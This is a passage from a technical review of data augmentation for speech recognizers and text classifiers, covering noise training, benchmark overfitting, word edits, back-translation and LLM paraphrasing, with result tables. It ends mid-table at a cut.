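In heavy noise, noise training nearly halved WER in Sundanese but raised it in Javanese, where masking did best. Pranida and colleagues conclude that noise training consistently did better on average, but the Javanese result for their most accurate model is an exception. The heavy-noise results also have limited practical value. The tests went down to a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 decibels, where the noise has 100 times the power of the speech, and a transcript with a WER near 100% is useless.

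These tests used synthetic noise and read sentences from the same collections as the training speech. In the Thai meetings that Tipaksorn and colleagues recorded, augmentation during fine-tuning helped much more, reducing WER on real distant microphones by 14 points. That shift was large and specific. The fine-tuning speech came only from a close microphone, and the simulated echo and office noise resembled what the distant microphones picked up. Augmentation can therefore still help a recognizer already trained on varied data, particularly when the fine-tuning recordings are much less varied than the speech it is meant to transcribe.

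### Public test scores and benchmark optimization

Comparisons between data and augmentation depend on the test sets, and developers can train recognizers to do well on public ones. Lebryk and colleagues define benchmark optimization as improvement in reported scores that comes from quirks of a benchmark and not from better transcription. Besides looking for copied transcript errors, they tested for it in two ways:

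- They silenced a number in a recording, such as the "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts", and checked whether the recognizer still produced it.
- They checked whether it switched between spellings that sound the same. Transcripts in VoxPopuli, the collection of European Parliament speeches, use "Mr", while LibriSpeech uses "Mister".

The highest-scoring open models often matched the reference transcript even when the sound was missing or ambiguous, by responding to acoustic cues in the recordings. The behavior continued when the researchers cloned the voices of speakers from the test set, but it often weakened with new speakers from the same parliament. In some cases, adding eight seconds of real test audio to the end of a recording restored the behavior. Models have many chances to learn such cues, since 40% of the speakers in VoxPopuli's test set also appear in the training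 portion of a widely used copy of the dataset.

Varied training data can look more useful than it is if it includes recordings from the same source as a test. The model can then learn that source's transcription habits, voices and acoustics, which it cannot learn from added noise. The joint model of Likhomanenko and colleagues had this advantage on all five public collections but not on the private videos, so its large improvement on the videos is better evidence of robustness. Radford and colleagues did not train Whisper on the benchmarks' own training sets, but its web audio could still have contained some test recordings. They removed overlapping transcripts only for TED talks, where they considered the risk higher.

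Several models kept their benchmark-specific behavior when either noise or echo was added to a public test set, so these changes do not solve the problem. Robustness tests built from altered LibriSpeech recordings, including parts of Speech Robust Bench, may therefore still favor models familiar with the originals. Some public tests also predict WER on private recordings better than others. Across the models of Likhomanenko and colleagues, WER on TED talks accounted for about 90% of the variation in WER on the private videos, compared with about 20% for WER on Common Voice. Lebryk and colleagues avoided familiar recordings by collecting parliamentary speeches from June 2026, after every model they tested had finished training.

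## Word-level and character-level edits to text

Developers of text classifiers also train on altered copies of their examples and look for edits small enough to leave the label correct. The simplest edits need only a dictionary of synonyms and a random number generator.

### Four edits and an edit rate

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, combined four such edits into a method whose name stands for "easy data augmentation". For each altered copy of a training sentence, their program picks one of these operations at random:

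- Synonym replacement: pick n words, skipping very common ones such as "the", and replace each with a random synonym.
- Random insertion: pick a word, again skipping common ones, and insert one of its synonyms at a random position. Do this n times.
- Random swap: pick two words and exchange their positions. Do this n times.
- Random deletion: delete each word with probability p.

Longer sentences can absorb more changes, so n = α · l, where l is the number of words and α is the edit rate. The deletion probability p equals α. If α is 0.1, the ten-word complaint "The waiter was friendly but the soup arrived cold again" gets one change:

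| Operation | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | The waiter was cordial but the soup arrived cold again |
| Random insertion | The waiter was friendly but broth the soup arrived cold again |
| Random swap | The soup was friendly but the waiter arrived cold again |
| Random deletion | The waiter was friendly but the soup arrived again |

Here the deletion happened to remove "cold", the reason for the complaint.

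Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks, including judging reviews and sorting questions by type. The table gives average accuracy without and with EDA.

| Network | 500 training sentences | 2,000 | 5,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 75.3% → 79.1% | 83.7% → 84.4% | 86.1% → 87.3% | 87.4% → 88.3% |
| Convolutional | 78.6% → 80.7% | 85.6% → 86.4% | 87.7% → 88.3% | 88.3% → 88.8% |

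The gain averaged 3.0 points across both networks with 500 training sentences and 0.8 points with all the data. All four operations helped at low edit rates, and a rate of about 0.1 worked well throughout. At high rates, synonym replacement lowered accuracy and deletion lowered it severely. Wei and Zou recommend 16 altered copies per sentence for a training set of 500 sentences, and four for 5,000 or more.

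The test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences, so these gains show that the edits help when data is scarce, but not that they make models robust to natural shift. The edits may also teach models little about language. *AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) only inserted punctuation marks at random, and did better than EDA on all five datasets. Random punctuation adds no new vocabulary, so much of the benefit probably comes from making the training sentences harder to memorize.

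### Replacing words with a masked language model

Choosing synonyms from a dictionary ignores the rest of the sentence. *Contextual Augmentation* (2018) instead replaces words with ones that a language model predicts from the context. In "the actors are fantastic", the model can replace "actors" with other words that fit. But *Recognising Biomedical Names* (2021) points out that it often predicts "bad" or "terrible" for "fantastic", which can contradict the sentence's label. The remedy is to draw the new word w from P(w | S, y) instead of P(w | S), where S is the surrounding words and y is the label. *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a later version, conditional BERT, which gives the label to a masked language model, a model trained to fill in hidden words.

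Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, use a masked language model without training it on the task:

1. Pick a fraction of the words and word pieces in a sentence. Hide 80% of them, replace 10% with random ones and leave 10% unchanged.
2. Have the model RoBERTa predict what belongs in each of these positions, and draw at random from its predictions.
3. Keep the original label, or have a classifier trained on the original data assign a new one.

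They made five new versions of each example and tested the method under natural shift, for instance by training on reviews of one product category and testing on others. The table gives accuracy in-distribution and then out-of-distribution. The first two networks classified reviews. The third, a RoBERTa classifier, predicted whether one sentence follows from another on MNLI, a dataset covering ten genres of speech and writing.

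| Augmentation | Recurrent, reviews | Convolutional, reviews | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2%, 66.2% | 71.7%, 67.6% | 84.3%, 80.6% |
| EDA | 67.6%, 63.6% | 69.1%, 65.7% | 83.4%, 80.3% |
| Conditional BERT | 70.2%, 66.6% | 71.7%, 67.5% | 84.2%, 80.3% |
| Back-translation | 70.6%, 66.5% | 71.8%, 67.9% | 84.2%, 81.0% |
| SSMBA | 71.0%, 67.3% | 72.1%, 68.3% | 85.7%, 82.4% |

Easy data augmentation (EDA) lowered accuracy on unfamiliar reviews by 2 to 3 points when each training set had at least 25,000 reviews. EDA had helped most with training sets of only 500 examples, and that benefit did not carry over to natural shift with plentiful data.

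SSMBA raised out-of-distribution accuracy in all three columns, but in-distribution accuracy rose almost as much, so its effective robustness is probably small. The clearest exception was film reviews, where one collection has short excerpts and the other has full-length reviews. SSMBA raised the convolutional network's out-of-distribution accuracy on them from 72.1% to 74.7% and left in-distribution accuracy unchanged. On one category of clothing reviews, SSMBA improved out-of-distribution accuracy with almost every size of training set from 24 to 25,000, so scarce data was not the only reason it helped.

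### EDA and back-translation with pretrained transformers

Wei and Zou did not expect EDA to help much with pretrained transformers, networks that learn from large amounts of general text before developers train them on a particular task. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested three of them, the base versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. They used six datasets:

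- SST-2 and RT: favorable and unfavorable film reviews
- SUBJ: subjective and objective sentences
- TREC: types of question
- STS-B: how similar two sentences are in meaning
- MNLI: whether one sentence follows from another

They trained on 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 examples, or on the full training sets of 3,900 to 8,700. They compared no augmentation with EDA and with back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back to get a different wording. Their version of EDA replaced words only with synonyms of the same part of speech, so the verb "back" in "to back the government" could not become "rear". They back-translated through German and kept whichever of six results differed most from the original.

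For each combination, they tried 30 settings, trained 20 models with the best setting and averaged the test accuracy of the ten models that did best on validation data. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. For the transformers, it shows the result from the better of the two methods. The figures for the older networks come from Wei and Zou and cover only EDA, on their own five datasets.

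| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (Wei and Zou) | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
| Convolutional (Wei and Zou) | +2.1 | – | +0.8 | – | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

XLNet and RoBERTa gained almost nothing from augmentation, even with 500 examples. For RoBERTa, training without augmentation was significantly better in 28% of the comparisons, although the two augmentation methods together had twice as many tuning runs, which should have given them a slight advantage.

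BERT gained more, but much of its average gain came from MNLI, where back-translation raised accuracy from 62.5% to 66.5% with 2,000 examples. For BERT, back-translation did better than EDA in 60% of the comparisons, by an average of only 0.18 points.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already teaches models to handle rare words and unusual sentence structures, as the edits would. BERT had the least pretraining of the three transformers and gained the most from augmentation. They also examined film reviews that a recurrent network classified correctly only with augmentation but RoBERTa classified correctly without it. In 100 of these reviews they found 206 words that appeared nowhere else, compared with an average of 116 in 100 random reviews. This evidence is suggestive, but the transformers differ in how they were pretrained as well as in how much.

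All six test sets were in-distribution, so the experiment tested whether augmentation compensates for scarce data. Longpre and colleagues thought augmentation might still help under natural shift if the pretraining text covered the new domain poorly.

### Later evidence on the pretraining explanation

Several later studies fit the explanation. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, trained classifiers with 5 to 100 examples per label. Augmentation with large language models had a greater effect on BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT than on RoBERTa, which was pretrained more thoroughly. But inserting words with a masked language model still raised accuracy noticeably when they trained only a small set of added parameters. Pretrained models can therefore benefit from word-level edits when data are scarce enough. These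 tests were also in-distribution.

The review *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026) finds that traditional classifiers usually gain substantially from EDA, while BERT's gains are modest and shrink as the dataset grows. Another review, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports that EDA often makes large language models worse on most tasks, because the edits disturb normal word use and links between distant words.

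Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used edits while pretraining a model on many passes through the same limited text. Replacing random tokens (words or word pieces) delayed overfitting and gave the lowest validation loss of any single method they tried. If edits make up for a lack of text, we would expect them to help here and to help less after pretraining on plentiful text.

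The SSMBA result on MNLI is harder to reconcile with the explanation. SSMBA improved a RoBERTa classifier by 1.8 points on out-of-distribution data, even though the new words also came from RoBERTa and so could add little that its pretraining had not covered.

Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, give evidence that synonym replacement can improve accuracy under shift without improving it in-distribution. They trained BERT to identify what a customer wants, using ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, and had people reword test questions with synonyms. Accuracy was 97.9% on the original questions but 76.8% on the reworded ones. Adding synonym replacement to the training data raised accuracy on the reworded questions to 90.5% and left it at 97.9% on the originals.

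Sengupta and colleagues found that BERT had learned to associate single words with answers. When someone wrote "plane" instead of "flight", it classified the question as being about types of aircraft. BERT had presumably seen both words in similar contexts during pretraining, but the ATIS questions were narrow enough for it to rely on a shortcut. On Snips, a more varied set of commands to a voice assistant, synonym replacement raised accuracy on reworded text only from 98.5% to 98.8%. Longpre and colleagues considered a similar reason for BERT's gain on MNLI, where the word "not" can reveal the answer. Pretraining may therefore make edits redundant in general, but not when a model can learn a misleading shortcut from the task's own examples.

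However, synonym edits do not always help when the domain changes. *Where are the Hidden Gems?* (2026) took classifiers trained on text from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tested them on text from other sources, after adding similar words from the training data to the test text. On one dataset, accuracy rose or fell by 1 to 6.5 points, depending on the model. The study concludes that the edits had no practical benefit.

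### Synthetic typing errors and real misspellings

People rarely make mistakes that resemble random swaps and deletions of whole words, but developers can imitate typing errors closely by deleting, inserting or swapping letters, or by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Much of the evidence comes from machine translation. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation.

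Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and from essays by language learners. They substituted these misspellings into TED talks wherever a word had one, which changed about 40% of the German words. The table gives BLEU scores for a recurrent network that reads German words letter by letter and translates them into English.

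| Errors in the training text | Clean test text | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| One letter replaced by a neighboring key | 32.9 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled words and neighboring keys, mixed | 32.0 | 15.6 |
| Real misspellings | 25.8 | 34.6 |

Training on synthetic errors worked well against the same synthetic errors but barely helped with real ones. Training on real misspellings helped greatly with real misspellings but reduced quality on clean text. The result on real misspellings overstates the benefit because the training and test errors came from the same lists.

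*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports a much better result from synthetic errors. Each word in the training text had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance each of a random letter deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. On German text with real misspellings in 39% of words, BLEU rose from 12.5 to 23.3. On clean text it fell only from 34.2 to 33.5.

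The kinds of errors explain most of the difference. None of Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic errors changed the length of a word. Yet when they examined about 40 real German misspellings, 32% were omitted letters and 34% reflected pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", which often changes the length too. Karpukhin and colleagues tested each type of error separately:

| Synthetic errors in training | BLEU on real German misspellings |
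|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Substitutions only | 12.0 |
| Swaps only | 14.0 |
| Insertions only | 15.0 |
| Deletions only | 17.4 |
| All except deletions | 15.0 |
| All four | 23.3 |

They saw the same weak transfer as Belinkov and Bisk when they used only substitutions or only swaps. They suggest that deletions and insertions teach the network to recognize groups of letters that have moved from their usual positions. The two studies also used different networks, and Belinkov and Bisk put errors in far more of the training words and kept the same errors throughout training, which may account for part of the difference in results.

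Training with synthetic spelling errors helped most when the text had unusually many misspellings. It raised BLEU by 3.4 when 9.7% of German words were misspelled, but by only 0.2 when 2.4% were. It brought no consistent gain on Reddit posts, where BLEU went from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French. Karpukhin and colleagues note that spelling mistakes are fairly rare in these posts, which differ from standard text mainly in slang, new words, grammar and emoticons. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports that noise imitating social media text did recover part of the lost quality.

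### Text that people typed themselves

Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, tested a Czech–English translator on 2,223 sentences that users had typed into a translation website, which are more natural than TED talks with real misspellings inserted. They used corrected essays and web discussions to estimate how often people make each kind of error, then added errors to the training text at those rates. BLEU on the users' sentences rose from 43.3 to 47.0. On hand-corrected versions of the same sentences, the translator scored 50.9 without augmentation and 50.5 with it, so augmentation recovered about half of the BLEU lost to errors. Running a grammar corrector before translation instead raised BLEU only to 44.1.

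For tasks with less training data, such as finding names in text, the corrector worked better than augmentation. In a grammatical analysis task, training worked best when the amount of added error was close to the real amount. Náplava and colleagues also conclude that the amount of error matters far more than the mix of error types. This need not conflict with the findings of Karpukhin and colleagues, because it concerns how much errors harm a model trained on clean text, not which errors are best to train on.

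For classifiers, the closest evidence comes from Sengupta and colleagues, who trained BERT with simulated keyboard errors and tested it on sentences in which they had replaced 15% of the words with real misspellings by people. The model had to identify what the customer wants and label details such as cities and times. The labeling scores are F1, which combines the share of details the model finds with the share of its labels that are correct.

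| Test | No augmentation | Simulated typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| ATIS, customer's request (accuracy) | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| ATIS, details (F1) | 86.5 | 94.6 |
| Snips, customer's request (accuracy) | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Snips, details (F1) | 91.2 | 95.3 |

Misspellings hardly affected the classification of whole sentences, so augmentation had little to correct. They hurt the labeling of individual words much more, and there augmentation recovered most of the loss. Scores on clean text changed by no more than 0.1 points, so augmentation helped with shift rather than making up for scarce data. Pretraining BERT further on text with simulated misspellings helped much less, raising F1 on the misspelled ATIS questions only to 86.8.

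Misspellings remain a problem for some much larger models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing errors on the keyboards of different languages and had people check that the errors were realistic. Both small and large language models lost accuracy, and training them to follow instructions may have made them more vulnerable. But *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites tests in which GPT-4 was nearly as resilient as humans, which would leave less for this kind of augmentation to improve.

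## Back-translation and paraphrasing

Developers can reword a whole sentence, rather than single words, by back-translating it or asking a large language model to paraphrase it. Both methods usually produce more natural sentences than random edits do, but Longpre and colleagues found that back-translation did little to improve well-pretrained classifiers.

### The round trip

Back-translation for a text classifier has these steps:

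1. Choose a pivot language, the language in the middle. French and German are common choices because good translators exist for them. Several pivots give more versions of each text. In *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019), 14 pivot languages yielded 431,000 new versions of film reviews.
2. Translate the text into the pivot language. A translation model builds its output piece by piece, from probabilities for what comes next. Beam search follows several of the most probable partial translations at once and returns the best complete one. Sampling draws each piece at random according to the probabilities, so it can give a different translation each time.
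3. Translate the result back, again with beam search or sampling.
4. Discard duplicates and texts whose meaning has changed. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), for example, keeps paraphrases with a similarity score of at least 0.85, because a lower threshold let through changes of meaning and a higher one removed useful variety.
5. Add the remaining texts to the training set with their original labels.

Suppose a reviewer writes "That film was wicked, I watched it twice", using "wicked" as slang for excellent. The table shows two possible round trips through French.

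| Result | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Ce film était génial, je l'ai regardé deux fois | That film was great, I watched it two times |
| Unfaithful | Ce film était méchant, je l'ai regardé deux fois | That film was nasty, I watched it twice |

Both new sentences enter the training set labeled as favorable reviews, but "nasty" does not fit that label. The error occurs in the translation into French, and the second translator cannot correct it because it receives only the French sentence.

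### Sampling temperature

With sampling, a setting called the temperature controls how much the rewordings vary. If the model gives each possible next word i a score z_i, the probability of drawing that word at temperature τ is

P(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model translates "génial" as "great" with probability 50%, "brilliant" with 30% and "wicked" with 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, "great" rises to 66% and "wicked" falls to 11%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "great" approaches 100%.

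In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) back-translated text through French at different sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 0, the back-translations were valid but identical to one another, and at 1 they were very diverse but barely readable. Temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9 gave the best classifiers.

Low diversity can be a bigger problem than unfaithful translation. When Cegin and colleagues checked a sample of back-translated texts by hand, 98% to 99% were valid, but about 80% were duplicates. They suggest using more pivot languages to increase variety.

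### The original use in machine translation

The term back-translation comes from machine translation, where the text is translated only once. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) used a German-to-English translator to produce English versions of German text that had none, then trained an English-to-German translator on the resulting pairs. The German that the model learned to produce was therefore written by people, and only the English input was machine-made. In classification, back-translation means translating a text into another language and back, then using the result as a new input with the original label.

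Adding 3.6 million German news sentences in this way raised BLEU, the usual translation score, from 22.8 to 25.7 on news. The quality of the back-translation made little difference. Sennrich and colleagues compared three ways of producing the English sentences, with BLEU scores ranging from 22.3 to 28.3. The resulting English-to-German systems, each combining four models, scored between 26.0 and 26.6, compared with 23.6 without the extra data.

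They also measured performance under natural shift by training translation models on news and other general text and testing them on TED talks. BLEU was 24.0 without back-translation and 25.5 with back-translated news. Further training on back-translated German TED talks raised it to 26.7, and on human-translated talks to 28.4. The back-translated talks helped because they brought in real German from the new domain, which translating a classifier's training examples into another language and back does not do.

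In a Turkish-to-English experiment, back-translating English sentences already in the training data improved BLEU by 1.7 on average, while back-translating new English text improved it by 2.7. Rewording alone, without new text, can therefore help, at least when training data are scarce.

### Consistency training

Xie and colleagues used back-translation to learn from texts without labels. A classifier should give the same answer for a text and its paraphrase, whatever the right answer is. Their method therefore minimizes two quantities together:

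E[ loss( f(x), y ) ] + λ · E[ D( f(u), f(t(u)) ) ]

The first is the ordinary loss on labeled examples (x, y). The second is a penalty on unlabeled texts u, where t(u) is a back-translation of u and D measures how far apart the two predictions are. The weight λ was usually 1. If p and q are the probabilities that the classifier gives each label for the text and for its paraphrase, the divergence is

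D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Suppose the classifier gives a review a 90% chance of being favorable but gives its paraphrase only 60%. Then D = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If both predictions are 90%, D is 0. Training holds the prediction for the original fixed and adjusts only the prediction for the paraphrase. An unfaithful paraphrase is harmful here too, because it trains the classifier to ignore a real difference in meaning.

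The table gives error rates on IMDb film reviews with only 20 labeled examples. The networks differ in how much pretraining they had.

| Starting network | Labeled reviews only | With consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43.3% | 25.2% |
| BERT Base | 18.4% | 5.5% |
| BERT Large | 11.7% | 4.8% |
| BERT Large, further pretrained on reviews | 6.5% | 4.2% |

These results were striking in 2019 because BERT Large had an error rate of 4.5% when trained on all 25,000 labeled reviews. They are now mainly of historical interest, since current language models can classify film reviews from instructions alone. The table also shows that consistency training helped less with more thorough pretraining, as its benefit fell from 18 points for the random network to about 2 for the most thoroughly pretrained one. On the harder task of predicting one to five stars from 2,500 labeled Yelp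 reviews, it reduced the latter network's error rate only from 32.4% to 32.1%.

On the same star-rating task, consistency training with paraphrases reduced a randomly initialized network's error rate from 50.8% to 41.4%, but only with a schedule that temporarily ignored labeled examples once the network had become confident about them. Without the schedule, the error rate stayed at 50.8%.

The paraphrases may not need to be good either. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports that replacing random words worked at least as well as back-translation on film, restaurant and product reviews. On a task using scientific text, consistency training with back-translation scored 7.5 F1 points below ordinary training. The study notes that the translation models had not been trained on scientific text. A translation model can therefore fail on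 the specialized language that a developer wants to cover.

### Paraphrases from language models

A language model can reword text while keeping its meaning when instructed to do so, without a pivot language. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, compared this method with back-translation on GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions. They added examples only for the five rarest emotions (embarrassment, nervousness, relief, pride and grief), which had between 75 and 291 examples each. For back-translation, they combined the results from ten pivot languages. They then trained two pretrained classifiers, LaBSE and DistilBERT.

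The table shows selected settings. "Words changed" is the share of distinct words that appear in only one of the two versions, and "similarity" is how close their meanings are, with a maximum of 1. The last two columns give the average F1 on the five rare emotions, out of 100.

| Added examples | Words changed | Similarity | LaBSE | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.1 | 17.4 |
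| Exact copies (five of each) | – | – | 32.7 | 30.7 |
| Back-translation, DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 | 37.7 | 38.7 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 34.1 | 31.3 |
| Back-translation, MarianMT | 0.80 | 0.48 | 34.0 | 29.8 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| Paraphrases, GPT-4, one per request | 0.82 | 0.70 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| Paraphrases, GPT-3.5, several per request | 0.81 | 0.69 | 38.8 | 26.6 |

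Back-translation with DeepL, a commercial translator, changed the fewest words and did best overall. Radliński and colleagues emphasize that it more than doubled DistilBERT's F1 on the rare emotions. But exact copies achieved over 60% of that improvement, and about 70% of LaBSE's. GPT-4 Turbo's texts hardly resembled the originals, yet they worked about as well as copies. Much of the benefit evidently came from giving rare emotions more weight in training.

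The ranking of the other methods is uncertain. GPT-3.5's paraphrases gave the highest score for LaBSE but did worse than copies for DistilBERT. The rare emotions have so few examples that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Inoshita (2026) reached a similar conclusion about repetition with larger training sets in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*. He trained DistilBERT on 5,000 examples from each of seven datasets, repeating each experiment five times. One method, EmbSMOTE, repeats real training examples from the same class instead of adding new text. On a 13-emotion version of GoEmotions, F1 was 46.0 without augmentation, 55.7 with paraphrases from Llama 3.1 8B, 59.5 with back-translation and 59.7 with EmbSMOTE. On datasets with classes of similar size, nearly all the methods scored within about 1 point of one another.

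In Inoshita's experiments, language models also tended to lengthen short texts and shorten long news and encyclopedia texts when paraphrasing them, while back-translation mostly preserved length. A classifier trained on the language models' paraphrases therefore gets fewer examples of very short or very long writing, even if every label is correct.

Paraphrasing is most useful when labeled examples are very scarce. Cegin and colleagues trained classifiers 267,300 times on six datasets, comparing paraphrases from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B with older methods. Inserting words with a masked language model was the best older method in 56% of cases, and back-translation in 26%. Paraphrasing had its clearest advantage over word insertion with 5 to 20 original examples per label, when its accuracy was 2% to 11% higher in relative terms if they trained the whole classifier. With 30 or more examples,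 the advantage shrank to between 0.5% and 4%, and word insertion outperformed paraphrasing more often.

Cegin and colleagues also compared time and cost. Making 15 new versions of each of 100 examples per label took 70 minutes and about $5 at 2024 prices with paraphrasing, 47 minutes and about $3 with back-translation, and 40 minutes and about 30 cents with word insertion. At these prices, the accuracy gain mattered more than the expense for most small projects, but with larger training sets there was often no gain.

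### Hausa and Fongbe

Back-translation needs a good translator, which many languages lack. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, tested it on Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. Hausa has about 58 million speakers, and earlier studies found that language models handle it fairly well. Fongbe has about 2.3 million speakers, and models often get its tone marks wrong. The researchers expected back-translation to help in Hausa and to help less, or do harm, in Fongbe.

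The experiments used two tasks that label individual words: finding names and dates, and identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The multilingual translator NLLB-200 translated sentences into English and back. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote new labeled sentences. The table gives F1 for the first task and accuracy for the second.

| Task | No augmentation | Back-translation | Gemini |
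|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, names | 85.1 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Fongbe, names | 84.2 | 84.2 | 82.4 |
| Hausa, parts of speech | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| Fongbe, parts of speech | 85.4% | 85.1% | 85.8% |

As expected, back-translation raised the part-of-speech score in Hausa, by 0.17 points, and lowered it in Fongbe, by 0.35. However, each result is an average of only two runs, and the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The Hausa result for names reveals little about the method, because the augmented training sets contained only two more sentences than the original 5,716. These results are therefore weak evidence that translation quality limits back-translation.

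The procedure had another weakness that a better translator would not fix. Adjovi and colleagues copied labels by position, so the third word of the new sentence received the label of the third word of the original. If the round trip changes the word order, words get the wrong labels. They found such errors in about 15% of back-translated sentences labeled for names and 10% of those labeled for parts of speech. Classifiers that label a whole text avoid this problem. The researchers also kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a final layer, which may have limited the effect of any augmentation.

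### Why translations use standard wording

In the film review example, even the faithful round trip turned "wicked" into "great". This happens partly because a translation model that searches for the most probable output favors common words. If human translators choose "great" half the time, a model that always picks the most likely word chooses it every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would keep the original proportions, but developers usually sample at a lower temperature to avoid errors.

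*Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021) measured this effect by having translation models retranslate their own training text, mostly speeches from the European Parliament. Words outside the 2,000 most frequent made up 12.1% of the original English, but only 10.7% of the English that a transformer translated from French and 9.8% of the English from an older recurrent network. French translated from English also lost rare words, so a round trip could lose them in both translations. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) examined 12 systems and found that many of the less frequent words disappeared altogether.

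Translating into the pivot language also removes information. "Génial" conveys that the reviewer liked the film, but not that the reviewer used English slang. A dialect word or an informal spelling is lost in the same way, unless the pivot language has an equivalent and the translator uses it.

Back-translation therefore tends to move training text toward standard language. This could help a classifier trained on casual messages and used on formal writing, but it is unlikely to help one trained on newspaper reviews and used on text messages, because the new examples will contain little slang. If the original data include some slang, the augmented copies will dilute it. These are inferences from how translators choose words, since none of these studies tested a classifier on a change of dialect or register alone.

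### Tests under natural shift

The results above for text classifiers and for Hausa and Fongbe all come from in-distribution tests. When Ng and colleagues tested back-translation on unfamiliar domains, the average gain was small, but results varied more across individual datasets. The table gives in-distribution accuracy first, then out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Dataset and classifier | No augmentation | Back-translation |
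|---|---|---|
| Amazon products, recurrent | 69.5%, 66.3% | 69.9%, 67.0% |
| Restaurants, recurrent | 62.5%, 61.3% | 63.4%, 62.1% |
| Restaurants, convolutional | 65.1%, 64.5% | 65.2%, 64.3% |
| Films, recurrent | 90.7%, 71.9% | 90.1%, 69.7% |
| Films, convolutional | 92.9%, 72.1% | 92.6%, 72.6% |
| ANLI, RoBERTa | 42.5%, 43.8% | 45.9%, 42.9% |

The largest loss was on film reviews, where the shift is between excerpts averaging 11 words and full reviews averaging 296. Rewording a review does little to prepare a classifier for this change in length. On ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, back-translation raised in-distribution accuracy by 3.3 points but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy by 0.9. However, people wrote the ANLI examples to fool existing models, so this shift is not purely natural.

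In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers under shifts such as training on tweets and testing on Yelp reviews. They started with 20 examples per label and had three language models paraphrase them or write new ones. They compared several ways of choosing which examples to include in the prompt, across 63 combinations of dataset, language model and starting examples.

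On in-distribution tests, showing the language model randomly chosen examples gave the best classifier in 20 of the 63 cases, and showing it none was never best. On out-of-distribution tests, showing none was best in 10 cases and random examples in only 6. The researchers suggest that examples lead the model to imitate the training data more closely, which helps on in-distribution tests but not under shift. The strategy that was most often best under shift, in 14 cases, first had the model generate some texts. It then showed the model the generated texts least similar to the text it had to paraphrase or, when it was writing new texts, least similar to a randomly chosen text. The advantage of this strategy was small and inconsistent, and the study compared prompts with each other, so it does not establish how much paraphrasing itself helps under shift.

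## When an augmented text no longer fits its label

Word edits, back-translation and paraphrasing all copy the original label onto a new text, which is safe only if the label still fits. The survey *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) defines a method's safety as the probability that the label still fits. Moderate noise in a recording leaves the transcript correct, but text consists of separate words, so few changes to it are that small, apart from misspellings.

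### Tasks that one word can upset

Ordinary augmentation programs produced all the altered copies in the table. The entailment example, where the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, comes from *FlipDA* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). The others come from *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024).

| Task | Original | Altered copy | Change in the correct label |
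|---|---|---|---|
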